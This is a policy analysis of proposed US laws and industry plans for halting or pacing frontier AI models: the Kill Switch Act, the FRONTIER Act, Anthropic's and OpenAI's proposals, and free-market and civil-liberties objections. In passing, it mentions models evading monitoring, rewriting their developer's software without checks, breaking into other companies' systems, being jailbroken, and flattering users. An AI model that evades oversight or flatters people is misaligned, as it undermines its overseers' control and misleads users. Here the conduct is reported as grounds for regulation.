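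Lieu and Moran could speed up emergency shutdown orders by shortening the Kill Switch Act's reporting deadline. The act would let a company wait 15 days to tell CISA after discovering that its model had been evading monitoring, even if the model was still running. New York and Illinois require large developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

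## The case for narrower powers: corrective orders and court approval

Under the Kill Switch Act, one cabinet secretary could shut a model down before anyone outside the government had seen the evidence. Some lawmakers and companies support government intervention but want less drastic orders or more proof. Officials would order a company to fix a particular problem, or present their evidence to a judge and ask for an injunction.

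The case for narrower powers is that officials will sometimes be wrong about a model, and a mistaken shutdown is very expensive. An order to repair one safeguard can leave hospitals and software companies with a working service. A judge can reject a weak case before it harms the model's users. The export controls of June 2026 are the obvious example of action without court review, because the Commerce Department never had to defend its evidence against Anthropic's models before a judge.

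### Outside evaluators under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wrote the most detailed bill of this kind, although it also contains an emergency power that is not narrow at all. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives larger companies more duties:

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
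| Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly outside audit |
| Also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire an outside evaluator that holds a Commerce Department license |

The auditor checks whether a company is following its own framework, while the evaluator judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. The evaluator's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a dangerous model could pass if it were useful enough. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving someone help with a weapon,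 carrying out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

Suppose Halden, the fictional company, is in the top group. Its evaluator reports that its newest model is rewriting Halden's software with nobody checking the changes, and recommends a second system to review them. Halden has 14 days to explain what it will do. The evaluator then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough, and Halden must send the opinion to Commerce within 30 days of receiving the report. Because the bill covers internal use, the evaluator can raise this problem before Halden releases the model.

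If Halden replied that it disagreed and refused to make the change, the bill wouldn't expressly fine it. The bill would fine Halden up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an evaluator, denying the evaluator access or not replying to its report. Commerce would have to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action," which might cover a refusal, but the phrase appears in a list of rules for evaluators and may apply only to them.

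The evaluators' independence is also a concern, since each company would choose its own evaluator. The bill addresses this with conflict-of-interest rules and by requiring Commerce to revoke an evaluator's license if a model it approved turns out to be unsafe. Evaluators would have good reason to report problems, because an evaluator could keep its license by showing that it had flagged the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company ignored.

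The evaluations would start slowly. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest companies could wait to be evaluated until a year after it licensed the first evaluator with the capacity to take a client. Commerce could raise the bill's compute and spending thresholds but not lower them, so it could not extend the rules if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power.

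### When a correction becomes a halt

A corrective order amounts to a halt if the company must keep the model offline until it fixes the problem. Anthropic needed about two weeks to train the new classifier that helped get Fable 5 back online. If nobody had known how to build one, the same demand for a fix could have kept the model offline indefinitely. A law that authorizes corrective orders therefore needs to specify whether the model can keep running during the repair.

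The FRONTIER Act could lead to a halt through its ordinary enforcement provisions. Companies in the two higher groups must comply with their own frameworks, and the attorney general can ask a court for an injunction to enforce this. Suppose Halden commits in its framework not to release a model that could help someone make a virus until the model's safeguards pass a test. If Halden released one anyway, a judge could order it to keep that commitment, and Halden would have to take the model offline.

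In that case, Halden would have set the condition for its own shutdown. The government would still have to convince a judge that Halden had broken its promise, but it wouldn't have to prove that a catastrophe was near. Companies might respond by making their promises vague, but Commerce could limit this by setting demanding minimum requirements for frameworks.

### The emergency power in section 8

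Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The Secretary could act without a judge's approval and without waiting for an incident. The power would apply to every developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue. It would clearly cover training, which Representative Ted Lieu said his Kill Switch Act was not meant to slow.

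The word "imminent" is also less restrictive than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk," so a risk can qualify even if the harm isn't close. If Halden's model could guide someone through making a virus today, the Secretary could argue that the risk exists today, even if nobody has tried. A court might require more urgency.

The June discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has no power to halt a model among its section headings on frontier AI, so the sponsors seem to have added one over the following weeks. The draft relied on transparency rules, incident reports, whistleblower protections and outside verifiers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

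Section 8 limits the Secretary mainly through procedure. The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, lasting at most 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to answer a company's request to lift it within 14 days. The Kill Switch Act has no comparable time limits.

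The FRONTIER Act is harsher in limiting access to the courts. The Kill Switch Act would let Halden go to court on the first day of a shutdown. Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, unless the company claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. Halden could ask for a hearing within the first 10 days, and the Secretary would have to support the order with adequate evidence. But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chose, would run the hearing and have 30 days to decide.

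A Secretary could therefore keep Halden's model offline for 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend the evidence in court. The bill forbids a second provisional order on the same facts, but one could be enough to hurt a product that may lose its lead within months. Halden would have little choice but to obey, because the fine for violating an order is up to $10 million a day and a willful violation can bring 10 years in prison.

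Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The sponsors appear to want to prevent a repeat of June. They might not succeed, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic relied on the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models. A future Secretary could cite the same risk and argue that the bill's limits didn't apply.

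### State law and the new office

Preemption brought the two sponsors together. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that overrode state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do in cybersecurity.

The June draft would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, Roll Call reported. The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or disclosures about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as examples of what this ban targets. States could still regulate businesses that use AI and protect children from it.

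On paper, the federal rules are at least as strict as the state rules they would replace. The FRONTIER Act's deadline for reporting incidents, for example, is much shorter than California's. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the federal reports and sue companies for violations. States would mainly lose the ability to add stronger rules later, as Illinois did in 2026 when it required independent audits.

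Cosponsor Scott Peters praised the bill's "clear, uniform" standards, according to the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI saw flaws but called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction," according to Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the preemption clause and the lack of a channel for whistleblowers.

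That second complaint needs a qualification, because the bill would let any member of the public, including employees, confidentially report an incident to Commerce. But *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the sponsors dropped the June draft's protections against retaliation, so a company could fire an employee who used the channel. California's protections for such employees would probably survive, because the bill does not take that subject away from the states.

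*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* raises a more practical problem. Only one line in the bill's definitions creates the official who would write the rules and license the evaluators, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill gives this official no staff or general budget, though three sets of rules would be due within 180 days. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024 provided for both staff and a general budget.

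The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August, cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a September committee vote and, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised version and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reported. The revision proposes an Office of AI Security to house the Under Secretary's work. It also seems to move away from narrow powers, since its structure reportedly resembles that of the SAFE AI Act.

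### Anthropic's October draft

Anthropic's bill would have limited the government's powers much more. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, after the company had been circulating it in Congress. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a license, and the bill would override some state laws.

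Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and a comparison with the FRONTIER Act supports them. Both texts require an imminent catastrophic risk, but Obernolte and Trahan's bill would let the Commerce Secretary act immediately, while Anthropic's draft would require officials to convince a judge first. The draft also wouldn't license evaluators, so the government couldn't discipline a lenient one by revoking its license.

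Anthropic said its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, but that would answer only one of the objections. After the June shutdown, the company had good reason to want a court involved. Under its draft, Commerce would have had to show that the Fable 5 jailbreak threatened an imminent catastrophe, which would have been very difficult because the jailbreak's seriousness was in doubt.

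### The cost of waiting for a judge

Whether a judge should have to rule before an agency can halt training or deployment depends on how often officials are right, how quickly courts act and how much proof the law requires.

Suppose government scientists suspect that Halden's hosted model can guide people through making a virus. If they are right, each day online carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an outbreak that would cost $100 billion, so the expected loss is $100 million a day. If they are wrong, each day offline costs Halden's customers $20 million.

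With an immediate order, a mistaken shutdown lasts 45 days and costs $900 million. If a judge has to rule first and takes 10 days, a justified shutdown starts 10 days late, at an expected cost of $1 billion. The immediate order is therefore better only if officials are right more than about 47% of the time. If the judge takes two days, the expected cost of waiting falls to $200 million, and officials would have to be right more than about 82% of the time.

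Those figures are for a judge who never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that the judge takes 10 days and wrongly rejects one in five justified requests because the law demands proof of an imminent catastrophe. After each wrong rejection, the model stays online for 100 days in total, until Halden replaces it. The average exposure to a dangerous model then rises from 10 days to 28, and the immediate order is better even if officials are right only about a quarter of the time.

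The real numbers are unknown, but the example suggests that the standard of proof can matter more than the court's speed. Congress could require a judge's approval but set a lower standard of proof than Anthropic's draft does. Federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order the same day, sometimes without hearing from the other side, and it usually lasts up to 14 days. A statute could similarly let a judge halt a model briefly on reasonable suspicion and require stronger evidence to extend the halt. A weak case would then delay Halden by two weeks at most, and officials would not need full proof at the outset.

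Even that might be too slow if Halden were about to publish the model's weights.

### Amodei's November plan

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei asked for much stronger government powers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the month after the leak. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the laboratories. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Trump's adviser David Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture."

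The November plan differs from the October draft in three main ways:

- **Training.** The October draft would let the government block a model by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Amodei wants it to be able to block the training itself, when the dangerous model may not exist yet.
- **The wait.** Under the October draft, nothing would happen until the government proved its case. The wait would apply to any much stronger model, even if nobody had found anything wrong with it.
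- **Evaluators.** The October draft would let evaluators work without a license. Amodei would put evaluators inside the companies, where they could see a model while its developer was still training and using it.

Amodei's plan is an outline, so Congress would still have to decide whether officials could block a training run themselves or would need a judge's approval. A judge would find a request to block a training run especially hard to decide, because a forecast made before training is unlikely to prove that a catastrophe is imminent.

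The wait avoids the problem of proving that a model is dangerous. If Halden finished a much stronger model on March 1, its engineers could keep using the old model to build the successor, but they couldn't use the new one for that work before April 30. Evaluators would have two months to test it. The burden would be the same whether the model was safe or dangerous, and everyone would know the maximum in advance.

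The wait would be hard to enforce. Halden's engineers might be allowed to use the new model for customer service software but not for training software, and much of a laboratory's code serves both purposes. Congress would also need to define "much stronger." A strict definition would delay routine upgrades, while a loose one would let Halden reach the same level in several smaller steps without waiting.

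### OpenAI's agreed limits

On November 30, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different way to slow development. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want the laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

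They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word in a text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. This would give companies a number to agree on, whereas Amodei's phrase "much stronger" doesn't specify one.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing the company's perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity could also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. That training can make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

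An agreement could take effect faster than a law, and companies could revise it as the technology changed. But it would not, by itself, give anyone the power to stop a company that broke it. Congress could authorize a halt when a company exceeded the agreed limits, but as with the other proposals, it would have to choose between letting an official enforce the limits at once and making the government go to court.

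## Industry and free-market objections

Altman, Brockman and Amodei all want AI companies to slow down together. Their critics ask why the companies need Congress to do that. In September, David Sacks told the companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Sacks is a venture capitalist who was the White House AI czar until March 2026 and still advises Trump on science and technology. House Speaker Mike Johnson made the same argument that week, telling reporters that the companies "can self-police," Roll Call reported.

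Part of the disagreement is about how large the danger is. "I think this is becoming a panic," Sacks said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Trump raised a different objection, writing that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies." His administration had used export controls against Anthropic three months earlier. He doesn't seem to mind the government being able to stop a model, as long as Congress doesn't write the rules.

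### From state bills to Congress

The industry's trade groups first organized against state bills. In August 2024, NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress, R Street and other groups urged California's governor to veto SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models (Chamber of Progress, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, 2024). He vetoed it the next month. Neil Chilson attacked the Center for AI Policy's licensing draft the same year.

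Several of the same groups next opposed New York's future RAISE Act, objecting in May 2025 that it would create a "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime," according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025). The legislature passed the bill in June anyway. NetChoice and the American Innovators Network had lobbied against it, and by November tech groups were pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). Hochul signed it, but the 2026 amendment cut its penalties by 90%. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the lobbying helped.

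In Congress, the trade groups' main goal is preemption. The Computer & Communications Industry Association was still arguing for a single national rulebook in late November 2026, after tech companies had lost the preemption fight in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Preemption requires a federal law, but several of the members of Congress who might support it want a halt power in the same bill.

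Think tanks have criticized halt powers more directly. In the spring of 2026, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration was considering an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation and Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute both wrote against the idea in May. Trump's June order made pre-release reviews voluntary. Castro and Lyons were responding to the proposed order rather than a bill, but most of their objections apply equally to Mitt Romney's 2024 bill and to the approval requirement in Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act.

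### Can officials judge a model before people use it?

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that a trial can measure a drug's risks because its chemistry is fixed, but nobody knows in advance how a model will respond to all of the almost unlimited requests it can receive. Even developers, who have full access to their models, can't predict or eliminate hallucinations (false answers presented as fact). Government testers are unlikely to do better, so Lyons concludes that their certificate would give the public "a false sense of security."

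Some faults also appear only after release. The Cato Institute made this point against Marsha Blackburn's draft bill, citing an OpenAI model that flattered its users too much, which the company corrected after users noticed. Cato argued that the bill's duty of care would force companies to repeatedly delay releases while they looked for problems that only the public was likely to find.

In May 2026, NetChoice opposed Illinois SB 315, which later became law, saying that there were no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing the safety of frontier models (*Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act also relies on private auditors and evaluators, so it would face the same problem.

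These arguments work well against certifying that a model is safe, since no test can rule out every danger. But a test can still find a danger, and officials only have to show that a model makes some particular disaster much more likely in order to stop the model. The evaluation in Romney's bill would measure that increase in likelihood.

Lyons himself praises Anthropic for discovering in its own tests that Mythos could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and for keeping the model from the public. So at least one serious risk was visible before release, and government testers with the same access could presumably have seen it. Castro opposes government approval but wants Congress to give the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, more money to evaluate frontier models, so he must expect the tests to reveal something.

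The June export controls are better evidence for the skeptics. If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right, officials knew what the model had done but misjudged how much that added to the danger. Judging the added danger takes expert staff, and the bills differ on whether to fund them. The June discussion draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, according to the Institute for Law & AI, but the FRONTIER Act gives its new Under Secretary no general budget.

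The knowledge argument is most persuasive against licensing before training, when there is no model to test. It hardly applies to the AI Kill Switch Act, under which the official judges something that has already happened.

Sacks and Lyons would rely on lawsuits instead. Lyons expects court cases to show, one at a time, which capabilities and design choices injure people, and he thinks industry standards would develop from the results. This could work for common, limited harms. But the standards would develop only after people had been injured, and a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth, so a developer worth $50 billion would lose no more from a $5 trillion disaster than from a $50 billion one.

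Free-market groups don't agree about lawsuits either. Cato opposed the part of Blackburn's draft that would let people sue developers over defective designs, because large laboratories can afford the legal costs and small ones may not. Sacks's main charge against Amodei is based on the same worry about putting small laboratories at a disadvantage.

### Who can afford the rules?

Sacks called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture," meaning rules that large companies can afford but startups can't. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he described the plan's requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb."

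The first premise is that testing and auditing a model costs roughly the same whoever owns it. If the cost were $10 million a year, it would take 0.05% of revenue from a company earning $20 billion and 20% from one earning $50 million. The second premise is that some startups will therefore give up or never start, leaving the largest companies with fewer competitors. Lyons adds that the survivors would have to standardize their products to meet the licensing requirements, so they would compete in fewer ways. If so, the leading companies profit from regulation and have a reason to ask for it, whether or not it makes anyone safer.

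Lyons cites as evidence about motives the economist Harold Demsetz's quip that utilities often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition," but doesn't doubt that Altman was sincere in asking for licenses in 2023. The size cut-offs in a particular bill are more useful for judging how many AI startups it would stop, since a quip about utilities is little evidence of that.

The FRONTIER Act requires outside evaluators only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue. A $10 million cost would be less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue. The act's safety framework and yearly audit requirements apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI. Cosponsor Scott Franklin said the bill concentrates on "the handful of companies" at the frontier, according to Ripon Advance. The Kill Switch Act exempts any company that earned less than $500 million from AI.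 Given these cut-offs, the capture argument mostly fails as an objection to compliance costs.

Sacks made a stronger case in October, when he criticized the bill that Anthropic had drafted. The bill would have classed a model as a frontier model if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold. The cluster of 20,000 chips from the first section would reach that number in about six days. Sacks wrote that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Over time, as computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to cross a fixed threshold.

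Safety advocates had criticized the same draft for requiring too little of the leading companies. Both complaints could be right, since a law can be too lenient on Anthropic and still too expensive for a startup. Sacks also conceded that some of the draft's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies," so at least some of his disagreement with Anthropic is about which companies the law should cover.

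His criticism of the November plan raises a different problem, which he called "the long tail of small custom models." Businesses often make these by adapting a much larger model. If a law counted the computing that went into the original, a furniture retailer's customer service model might qualify as a frontier model. Congress can avoid this by counting only the computing that the retailer itself used, or by adding a revenue test. But exempting every small model would also exempt those that, as VandeHei and Allen point out, worry safety advocates because people can download and customize them until few safeguards remain.

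Even careful cut-offs leave large companies with one advantage. The emergency power in section 8 of the FRONTIER Act has no revenue cut-off, so it could reach a startup. It costs nothing until the Commerce Secretary uses it, but a startup with one model might not survive 45 days offline, while Google could rely on income from its other businesses. Investors would know this before investing. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 draft added compensation for companies that turn out to be blameless, which would help more than another exemption from paperwork.

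Some supporters of regulation also fear capture. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in the left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026) called Trump "a fool" for saying that AI needs no regulation, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. On that view, the companies' influence is a reason for Congress to write its own bill.

### Would a halt give China the lead?

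Speaker Johnson said in September that "we will lose our edge to China" if Congress imposes a moratorium on AI development. Some Democrats share the concern. Representative Sam Liccardo, who wanted Congress to set rules, warned in an op-ed that excessive regulation would "hand China the keys to the 21st century" (Liccardo 2026).

Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, gives the reasoning in more detail:

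1. Developers often finish a new model within months, so a delay of a few months matters.
2. Government reviews are slow. The Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft.
3. Developers in other countries would keep working and would face fewer constraints.
4. American companies would therefore fall behind, while dangerous models would still appear elsewhere.

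The first premise is hard to dispute, but the second is much too pessimistic for most of these bills. Romney's bill would allow 95 days for a first review and its notice, and a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would last at most 45 days. The June export controls lasted 18 days. Castro's fear is more realistic for Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill, which sets no time limit on testing.

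The third premise is weaker than it looks, because China also controls releases. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, describes how Chinese regulators turned a light registration requirement into a licensing system by withholding approval until a model satisfied them on safety and "core socialist values." The institute offers this as a warning to Washington, but it also means that Chinese developers already need their government's permission to release a product at home, and their best models are only some months behind the American ones. They might be closer without the controls, but a government veto over releases has not stopped them from competing.

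The conclusion depends heavily on whether the government halts deployment or training. Suppose American developers are six months ahead. If a law delays the release of every finished model by 30 days, their lead in released models falls to five months and stays there, because they can train the next model while officials examine the last one. If the law instead stops training for a month in every six-month generation, the delays add up, and the lead is gone after six generations.

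Johnson's warning is therefore a good argument against a long halt to all training. The main 2026 bills, however, would let officials stop particular models, and Amodei also opposes a general pause. His proposed wait of 60 to 90 days falls between halting all training and stopping particular models, since engineers could keep building the next model but without help from the newest one.

Delaying a model's release can also protect the US lead over China, because rivals can't use distillation to copy a model that stays inside the company. But only the company would then have access to the model. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued, in remarks reproduced by Encode, that many of the most concerning risks come from how companies use frontier models internally. Extra barriers to release would lengthen the period when the public and independent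 experts have no access. This objection doesn't depend on competition with China, and it is a serious one against a power that covers only release.

### Models that are already out

A halt order can't recall an open-weight model after people have copied it, and American law can't stop a foreign company from publishing one. Castro compares this to encryption, where restricting the main American providers would do little to stop determined criminals from finding the same tools elsewhere. If officials shut down the hypothetical company Halden's hosted model, an attacker could download a Chinese model instead, and the people who lost access would mostly be honest customers.

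This assumes that the Chinese model is about as good. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, but they trail the strongest American models by some months. A halt would therefore delay an attacker, perhaps by as long as that gap. The delay would be very useful if people spent it fixing insecure software, which Castro argues is the deeper problem and where the country should concentrate. It would help less against an engineered virus, because nobody can prepare a vaccine for a virus they have never seen.

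Representative Ted Lieu answers that hosted models are the urgent problem. According to his office, he said in August that "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies. A power limited to those models would leave a large gap but would cover the systems behind that summer's break-ins. Lieu has since become chair of the House Democratic caucus and wants his bill passed before the new Congress begins, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

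Critics also argue that a halt power might stop American companies from publishing weights at all. Suppose Halden publishes a model and the Commerce Secretary later orders the company to end deployment under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act. Halden couldn't switch off copies people had already downloaded, and because it could be fined up to $10 million a day, its lawyers might well advise against publishing. Researchers and small companies that depend on free models would then have more reason to use Chinese ones.

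Congress has never enacted such a power, so the size of this effect is a guess, and it would vary by bill. Lieu says the Kill Switch Act as written doesn't affect open-weight models, which if anything gives a company a small reason to publish its weights. Congress could remove much of the fear about the FRONTIER Act by adding a sentence stating that a developer complies with an order if it stops distributing the weights and supporting the model. This would keep the law from punishing a company for failing to do the impossible, but it wouldn't make published models any safer.

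### Where the opponents disagree

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on September 12. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training and releases, while Altman and Brockman have proposed shared limits. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation." *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic."

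Anthropic has voluntarily postponed some releases and delayed the main training of its next model by six weeks, VandeHei and Allen reported. Sacks could fairly cite this as proof that a company needs no law to be careful. Amodei replies that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." A company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. If the companies agree to wait together, they risk breaking antitrust law, and Sacks has rejected their request for a waiver as an attempt to "form a cartel." He can't easily tell them to agree among themselves while refusing them legal protection for doing so.

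Companies that buy AI services also have reason to worry about shutdown orders. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warned that such orders under Lieu's bill raise concerns about business continuity. These concerns are a reason to prefer narrow orders and advance notice, and they apply equally to a shutdown under export law.

The events of June have also divided free-market critics. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute still thinks that a government vetting system would lead to regulatory capture, political favoritism and legal uncertainty. But Londoño (2026) argued in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that the administration's improvised controls were worse than formal licensing. An agency acting under a statute would have to publish its reasons and hear appeals, within limits set by Congress. Anthropic instead had to negotiate in private, without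 knowing what would make its model safe enough to release. Londoño wants Congress to pass a law with clear criteria that apply only to significant risks.

His Cato colleague Jennifer Huddleston warned against rules based on assumptions about where AI is heading. But Huddleston (2026) also wrote, in *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, that creating any national policy framework for AI is Congress's role.

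Londoño's position is more convincing than Sacks's or Johnson's. Sacks and Johnson argue as though the government would leave AI companies alone without a new law, but the Commerce Department has already taken two models offline and reserved the right to do it again. Fears that officials will misjudge models, favor large companies or weaken the United States against China apply to that power too, especially since it has no published standard or deadline.

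## Civil-liberties objections

A published standard and a deadline would also address some of civil-liberties groups' objections to the June export controls. But these groups worry less about AI companies than about people who publish models, rely on them, or want to know how the government uses them.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, responded to the controls on June 18. It wrote that restricting access to AI models raises "the same constitutional and speech concerns" as the government's attempts to restrict encryption in the 1990s. EFF also accuses the administration of retaliating against Anthropic. However, it accepted that real cybersecurity risks "may ultimately justify limited regulations."

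Two years earlier, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) had made a more detailed argument in comments to a Commerce Department agency. CDT (2024) warned that courts would probably treat a licensing requirement for publishing a model's weights as a prior restraint, meaning a government restriction on speech before publication. CDT is comfortable with strong audit and transparency rules for companies that use AI to decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment, and it said the government has broad power to impose them.

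Other groups have said less about halt powers. The American Civil Liberties Union told senators that states should be free to regulate discriminatory uses of AI (ACLU, 2025). The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained of harms from "an unregulated AI industry" in *Trump’s AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (EPIC, 2025). Access Now, another digital-rights group, signed a coalition letter, posted by Check My Ads, that asked Congress for a strong federal minimum that states could exceed. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) says in *Senate's Rush to Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody* (Coleman, 2026) that AI laws should target illegal conduct without burdening the exchange of ideas.

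None of those four statements is about stopping a frontier model, so they don't show whether the groups would support giving agencies the power to halt one. EFF and the ACLU do not appear to have commented on the AI Kill Switch Act.

### The encryption case

The dispute EFF had in mind began when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote a short encryption program called Snuffle. He asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish it. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed one, even for the academic paper explaining it. Bernstein sued, with EFF representing him, and the department then dropped its claim about the paper. In 1996 President Clinton moved the licensing of such software to the Commerce Department, under the same Export Administration Regulations that Howard Lutnick used against Anthropic 30 years later.

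The Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority found that programmers write source code partly for other people to read, much as mathematicians write equations, so publishing it is expression. The government argued that it cared only about what the code did on a computer. The majority answered that expression doesn't lose its protection just because it is also useful.

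Under the encryption rules, officials could refuse a license whenever they thought publication was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but there was no deadline if they referred the application to the president, and a rejected applicant could not go to court. The judges compared this with three safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision quickly, and the censor must go to court and prove its case. The encryption rules failed on time limits and court review, so the judges did not decide whether the government always has to go to court first.

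They also explained how building permits differ from the encryption rules. A city might refuse a permit to punish a newspaper, but it rarely gets the chance, while the encryption rules regularly put scientists' work before a censor. On this reasoning, Congress could defend a permit for a data center more easily than a permit to publish model weights.

The opinion has no legal force because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case before more judges, and the government settled before they ruled. Other courts still took up its reasoning. In 2001 the Second Circuit agreed that the First Amendment covers source code for unlocking DVDs, but upheld an order against distributing the code. So even if weights are speech, the government can sometimes stop their publication.

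### Are weights speech?

Programmers can read source code, but nobody can learn what a developer wanted to say by reading a model's billions of weights. The closest comparison to weights in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) is object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether object code is expression, so *Governing AI R&D* overstates the ruling when it says the court denied object code protection.

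Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are instructions to a machine. He borrows the law professor Orin Kerr's example of a new padlock. Handing somebody the padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. CDT answers that people do read weights, by running the model, and get language and images back. On that view, weights are more expressive than encryption software.

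Rozenshtein is more convincing about the weights, because CDT's argument depends on what the model produces. The case for protecting a model's answers is much stronger than the case for protecting its weights. In *Governing AI R&D*, Alex Mark and Aaron Scher expect courts to treat text a person makes with a model as that person's speech, but not to recognize the model as a speaker. The First Amendment also protects people who want to receive information, including foreign propaganda.

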